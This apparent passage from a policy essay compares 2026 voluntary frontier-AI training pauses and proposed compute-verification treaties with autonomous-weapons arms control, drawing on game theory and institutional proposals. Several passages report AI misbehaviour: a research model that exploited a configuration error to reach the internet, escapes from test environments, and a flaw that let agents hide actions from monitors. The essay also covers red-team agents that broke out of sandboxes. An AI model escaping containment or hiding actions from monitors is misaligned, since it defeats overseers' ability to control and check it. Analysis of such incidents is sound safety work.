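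| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model's unauthorised behaviour | Existing products |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Stronger security and better alignment | Current Claude models; smaller research projects |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, reported that it also added security controls. These measures did not prevent the September incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the 11-day pause that followed, OpenAI directed teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training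 after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and, when it resumed training, barred its models from the internet.

Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

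Anthropic presented its delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model as a precaution. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, so delaying it postpones the later stages. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that make models more capable. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems and set up tightly restricted computers to protect its models from theft.

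Anthropic also began an experiment in limiting recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that this gives researchers time to study the new model, which Anthropic may still use for safety and security work. The company decides which research counts as safety work, and safety research is often hard to separate from capabilities research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

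Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the training start. Anthropic released new versions of its models on 22 September and 9 November, so its current products arrived on time. Its 26 October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported eleven days before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches still believes that the company delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a useful, if accidental, form of verification, but it applies only to companies that sell shares to the public.

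Investors do not seem to have treated six weeks as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A stock index was adding the company that evening, which required some funds to buy the shares, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

### How far restraint goes without a treaty

The pauses show that a company can stop frontier training at short notice without collapsing. Opponents of the 2023 pause letter often said that nobody would stop. The letter, however, asked every laboratory to stop verifiably for at least six months. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, and Anthropic's delay lasted at least 42 days. Each applied to one company, which alone decided when to resume.

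Two of OpenAI's three decisions followed a failure it had already seen in its own systems, and the third concerned behaviour it had observed in a particular model. Only Anthropic's delay rested on a forecast, and it came after a summer of incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Voluntary restraint in 2026 was mostly a response to harm, much as the mine ban was. Companies used it to repair specific faults, then went back to building more capable systems. This offers little reassurance to anyone who mainly fears a harm that leaves no time for repairs.

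Amodei defends acting alone by arguing that rivals will copy good practices because employees and customers reward them. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a practice, those companies take more interest in it. There is some evidence for this. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI then promised the same. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because evaluators with that much access would also see trade secrets.

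Armies and governments have also made voluntary statements. In 2018 the head of Germany's military cyber command said it had no intention of procuring fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch welcomed such statements but said that intending not to buy a weapon differs from committing to ban it, and that nobody knew exactly which weapons Germany meant. Anthropic's change of policy in February illustrates the difference between an intention and a binding commitment, since the company could withdraw its promise as easily as it had made it.

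The companies say they cannot go much further alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, says that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. The company wants common standards so that cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. As a first step, it has begun to publish how well its models predict text, a measure of progress that companies usually keep secret. Business Standard points out that neither company has defined when a system becomes too capable to deploy. Both would benefit from rules that bind their competitors, so their requests are partly self-interested, but their account of the competitive pressure may still be right.

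Amodei's own figures suggest how long a company could wait. A six-week pause would use up an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would use up at least half of it, and possibly all. Under its February policy, Anthropic no longer promises to stop once its lead is gone.

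## Where does the comparison fail?

Armies and AI companies both say they won't stop alone because their rivals would carry on. An agreement removes that reason only if each party can check that the others are complying. Checking would be much easier for large AI training runs than for autonomous weapons.

### Checking a drone and checking a data centre

If a treaty required a person to approve every attack, an inspector could examine a drone and confirm that its software waits for an operator to press a button. The army could change that setting the next day, though, and the drone would look the same. Records of each approval might help, but an army at war is unlikely to hand them over because they would show how it finds and chooses its targets.

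*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. Several of those on military AI acknowledge that it is hard to verify what a weapon's software does. They suggest limiting a few well-defined capabilities or, where verification wouldn't work, relying on shared norms and more openness between armies.

Training a frontier model takes a large building full of specialised chips. The amount of computation in a training run is:

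number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies have used since 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a company has 100,000 of them running at 40% of top speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how much electricity it uses can work out the largest model the company could have trained there.

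Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that relies on this kind of calculation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the first version in November 2025. The checks would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on limits. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone who plans to use more than 10²² has to declare the run and let inspectors monitor it.
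2. Governments track the chips. Few companies can make them, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory to the buyer. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s has to keep the chips in a declared facility.
3. Inspectors check how the chips are used, for example by comparing the declared training runs with the facility's logs and electricity use.
4. Governments prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

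Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty can ignore smaller groups of chips. That limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, calls many of its numbers guesses. It adds that a final treaty might leave such details out, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Each member of that treaty settled inspection details with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

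Other proposals add institutions to these checks. Belfield (2025) suggests that national regulators collect reports on how data centres are used, that an international agency modelled on the IAEA monitor the regulators, and that a separate agreement control the spread of advanced chips. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on deployment as well as development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Limits on deployment could also cover how many copies of a model a company runs.

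Donald Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said of China in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His claim about verification is too strong for the largest data centres, which satellites can find, but closer to the truth about what happens inside them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants governments to speed up work on verification technology because agreements between countries that distrust each other will need it, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues.

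Better verification technology would not remove the political difficulty of agreeing on inspections. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors needed to visit, but visits could also be used for spying. AI has the same problem, because evidence that a training run is permitted may also reveal how a company trains its models. Future chips might use cryptography to prove how much computation they had done without revealing anything else. The article predicts that some doubt would remain and that opponents of a deal would use it to demand more inspections.

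It therefore considers a weaker agreement in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs without limiting their size. Each would get some warning of the other's progress. The agreement would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, but the two governments could learn whether the checks worked before relying on them to enforce a limit.

### What the checks would miss

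Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but accept that new ways of developing AI could weaken it. Better algorithms are the most obvious threat. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because inspectors would have to monitor what scientists work on, and a new algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics.

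A government or company could also spread a training run across many small sites, some of them in countries outside the agreement. One hundred groups of 16 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data. In practice they would lose a good deal, because ordinary internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. Engineers are working to reduce this loss. Hatz notes that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

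Openly released models are harder still to control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can copy them and continue training the model with far less computation than the original training took. Nobody can copy nuclear material this way. The Associated Press describes cheap, openly available models as China's main strategy, and reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants more American ones. Inspectors might confirm that nobody was training a larger model, but they could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

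A limit on AI is easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, but this advantage shrinks as algorithms improve and companies release more capable models. A weapons ban would have to rely more on reputation and on investigations after an attack.

### Who loses when one side cheats

An army that breaks a weapons ban expects to gain by breaking it. The table shows this for two countries that can each hold back or build the weapon. Higher numbers are better for that country, and only their order matters.

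**Rivalry**

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by building whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both build and get 2, though both would get 3 if they held back. Inspections alone don't solve this, because A would want to build even if it were certain that B was complying. They help only if A expects B to detect a violation and respond quickly enough to cancel the gain.

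In the RAND Corporation paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) applies this game to the United States and China. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI.

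The second table assumes a 50% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it, and gives that outcome a value of 0. This halves every payoff in which someone builds. The sizes of the payoffs now matter as well as their order.

**Shared danger**

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0.5, B gets 2 |
| **A builds** | A gets 2, B gets 0.5 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

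If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (3 instead of 2), so neither country gains by cheating on an agreement the other is keeping. But if A expects B to build, A still does better by building (1 instead of 0.5). Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare AI competition to this kind of game, called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Both hunting the stag and both hunting rabbits are stable outcomes, but both hunters do better with the stag.

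The result depends on how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is and how confident it is that the other government will comply. The next table gives the confidence it needs at different levels of risk, using the same payoffs.

| Believed chance that superintelligence kills everyone | Payoff from building alone | Confidence needed that the other side will comply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | No confidence is enough |
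| 30% | 2.8 | 78% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 8% |

Below 25% the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, verification becomes more useful because it can give a government confidence that its rival is also holding back. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained. The table also assumes that a race is no more dangerous than a single project. If a race raised the risk from 50% to more than 75%, a government would do better to hold back even if its rival were building.

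Supporters of a ban think superintelligence belongs in the shared-danger table. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder too. In its *Summary* of the treaty, MIRI calls catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. The tables support these arguments only if both governments consider the risk high enough.

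They also have to think the prize is small enough. If controlling superintelligence alone were worth 30 instead of 4, a government would want to build it unless it put the risk above 90%. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear behind such a high number, that one country might gain a lasting advantage large enough to threaten others' survival. They doubt this is possible, but think the fear might be enough to start a preventive war. The United States could promise not to abuse such power, but its rivals might not believe it would keep that promise under a new president or when tempted by overwhelming strength. An agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence would not need that promise.

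Autonomous weapons also endanger the armies that use them, because fast systems could start a war that nobody wanted. But the military advantage is immediate and certain, while the danger is uncertain and lies in the future, so most governments see the choice as the rivalry table describes it.

It's less clear how governments see advanced AI. Trump says the nation that leads in AI "wins", which fits the rivalry table. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as a danger that doesn't depend on which country's company made the model. It also raises the suspicion that Washington could use arms control language to preserve its lead. Soviet leaders had the same suspicion about the American Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, and rejected it.

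If only one government believes in the danger, an agreement is unlikely to last. Suppose government A puts the risk at 50% and government B puts it at 10%. B expects a payoff of 3.6 from building alone and 3 from complying, so it builds, and A then does better by building too. A's higher estimate doesn't change this outcome unless A can persuade or threaten B.

The size of the leader's advantage also affects whether both sides want a deal. According to an article in Lawfare, a truce makes more sense the closer a race is, because neither side can count on winning. A country that expects a lasting lead has less reason to accept a truce. Finke assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. However, in a model that Hatz reviews, close rivals are particularly dangerous while they are still racing, so the best time to negotiate may also be a dangerous one.

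Governments have accepted intrusive checks when they were frightened enough. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke thinks such beliefs help explain why members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty later accepted inspections that no earlier voluntary agreement had required. AI has not frightened leaders to a comparable degree. According to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian reprint of a Foreign Affairs essay, this summer's escapes from test environments alarmed Washington but were too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure.

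### Armies and AI companies

A government that signs a weapons treaty gives up something its own armed forces want, whereas a treaty on frontier training would mostly restrict private companies. Chesterman points out that a few firms in a few countries control the computing power, cloud services and model development that frontier AI requires. That concentration makes a limit on AI easier to enforce, since a regulator can inspect a company, fine it or block its chip shipments.

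The United States has already restricted access to advanced AI models without a treaty. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company had to disable both, as Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI recounts in Persuasion. But this may have made an international agreement harder to reach. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* predicts that other countries will be reluctant to give up Chinese models now that they know they can suddenly lose access to American ones.

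US limits on AI would also affect China before its government agreed to anything. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would leave Chinese ones with weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. The US would therefore lose less by acting first than an army would, but only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work.

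The power to regulate companies is of little use if lawmakers can't agree to use it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, calculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill might get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks is much harder. Yet about four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

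Companies and armed forces are also connected. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. If governments come to depend on frontier models for defence, they will have the same reason to resist limits on AI as they have to resist limits on autonomous weapons, and companies will have a powerful ally in opposing those limits.

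### One purpose and many

An autonomous weapon is designed to attack, although its camera, motors and navigation software have other uses. A frontier model can write software, tutor a child or help plan a military operation. This range of uses led to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. According to Chesterman, Amodei asked that Claude, the company's general-purpose model, not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

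A frontier model has many uses, so a ban on training would affect far more people than a ban on a weapon, and many would lose something they value. The range of uses also makes the usual form of arms control less suitable, since negotiators can't simply prohibit the harmful device and leave the useful ones alone. Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because the competition is over a general technology, but they still use it for the military part.

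But AI's usefulness also gives negotiators something to offer. Hatz describes the "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict chips for countries that stayed out. Poor countries might then gain more by joining than by building their own models. Negotiators on autonomous weapons have no such reward to offer, because governments want these weapons to gain a military advantage over others.

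The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, which has caused resentment for decades. An agreement that let American and Chinese companies keep their most capable models while denying other countries the chips to build their own would also seem unfair to those countries. It would probably cause more resentment, because AI matters more to ordinary businesses than nuclear weapons do.

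### The law that already exists

Opponents of a weapons treaty can point to the law of war, which will still bind armies if the talks in Geneva fail. No comparable law covers the training of AI systems. Laws on hacking and faulty products usually apply only after harm has occurred. Chesterman thinks existing law on human rights and product liability can deal with problems such as bias and unsafe products if courts apply it. The main gap he sees in global rules is the lack of a limit on AI that people could not control or contain. If such AI caused harm, a legal remedy afterward might be useless.

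Some governments have begun to regulate developers directly. The European Union requires companies that train the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists several American state laws. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects California's choices in applying its law to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. These laws mostly concern documents, tests and reports, and none sets a maximum size for a model.

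Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would go further. Common Dreams reports that they include independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Congress has not passed them, and federal policy still relies mostly on voluntary commitments.

International rules are weaker still, and most are non-binding. The United Nations found in 2024 that only seven countries, all wealthy, had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI governance, while about a hundred had joined none. After AI companies issued warnings in September 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent legal work to regulate AI.

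The lack of comparable international law on AI strengthens the case for new law, because opponents can't say that existing law is enough. It also makes the new law harder to write. Supporters of a weapons treaty could start from more than a century of agreed principles, military lawyers who knew them and a forum that met every year. Negotiators on AI would have to settle basic terms first, and if they failed, each country would be bound only by its own laws.

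### Reasoning by analogy

Researchers have compared AI to fire, climate change, contact with aliens and nuclear weapons. Hatz found that critics of the nuclear comparison usually object that AI is software, that private companies develop it, that it has many uses, and that governments don't agree on its dangers as they largely did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, the comparison also overstates the success of nuclear governance, which is still uncertain.

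She still thinks the comparison is useful in three ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. Researchers can adapt concepts from it, such as deterrence, and learn to avoid policies that failed. It also makes bold ideas easier to discuss, because governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. She thinks researchers learn something even when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

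Her argument is persuasive about ideas but less so about warnings. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if the cause of that failure is also present now. If Soviet leaders rejected the plan mainly because it would have preserved an American monopoly, the warning applies to any AI agreement that locks in an American lead. If they rejected it mainly because the Cold War was beginning, we can learn less from the failure about how to design an agreement than about when to propose one. Nobody can rerun history without one of these causes to see whether the plan would have succeeded.

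Secrecy is a better example of a lesson that transfers. Soviet spies obtained important details of the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that a laboratory shouldn't count on secrecy to preserve its lead while it postpones safety research until just before it builds powerful AI. The lesson holds even if AI is unlike a bomb, because it requires only that rivals want the information and that people or computers can leak it, which is probably even truer of software.

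In some respects, autonomous weapons are more like frontier AI than nuclear weapons are, because they depend on software and are still changing quickly. But talks on them have not produced a ban, possibly because of the consensus rule, disputes over definitions, opposition from powerful states, the weapons' growing usefulness in war, or some combination of these. It is unclear from the talks which reason mattered most, and each has a different implication for AI. For example, moving the talks to another forum would remove only the consensus rule.

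Hatz's review doesn't settle how good the weapons comparison is, because she excluded works that argue for extending existing agreements to AI-enabled weapons. She also warns that AI may change so fast that the most relevant precedent changes before researchers finish studying it. The weapons comparison has already changed in this way. When Aguirre made it in 2020, he could call autonomous weapons an easy first case because no strong interest group was defending them, and frontier AI companies had few customers to lose. Strong interest groups now defend these weapons, and the companies have many customers.
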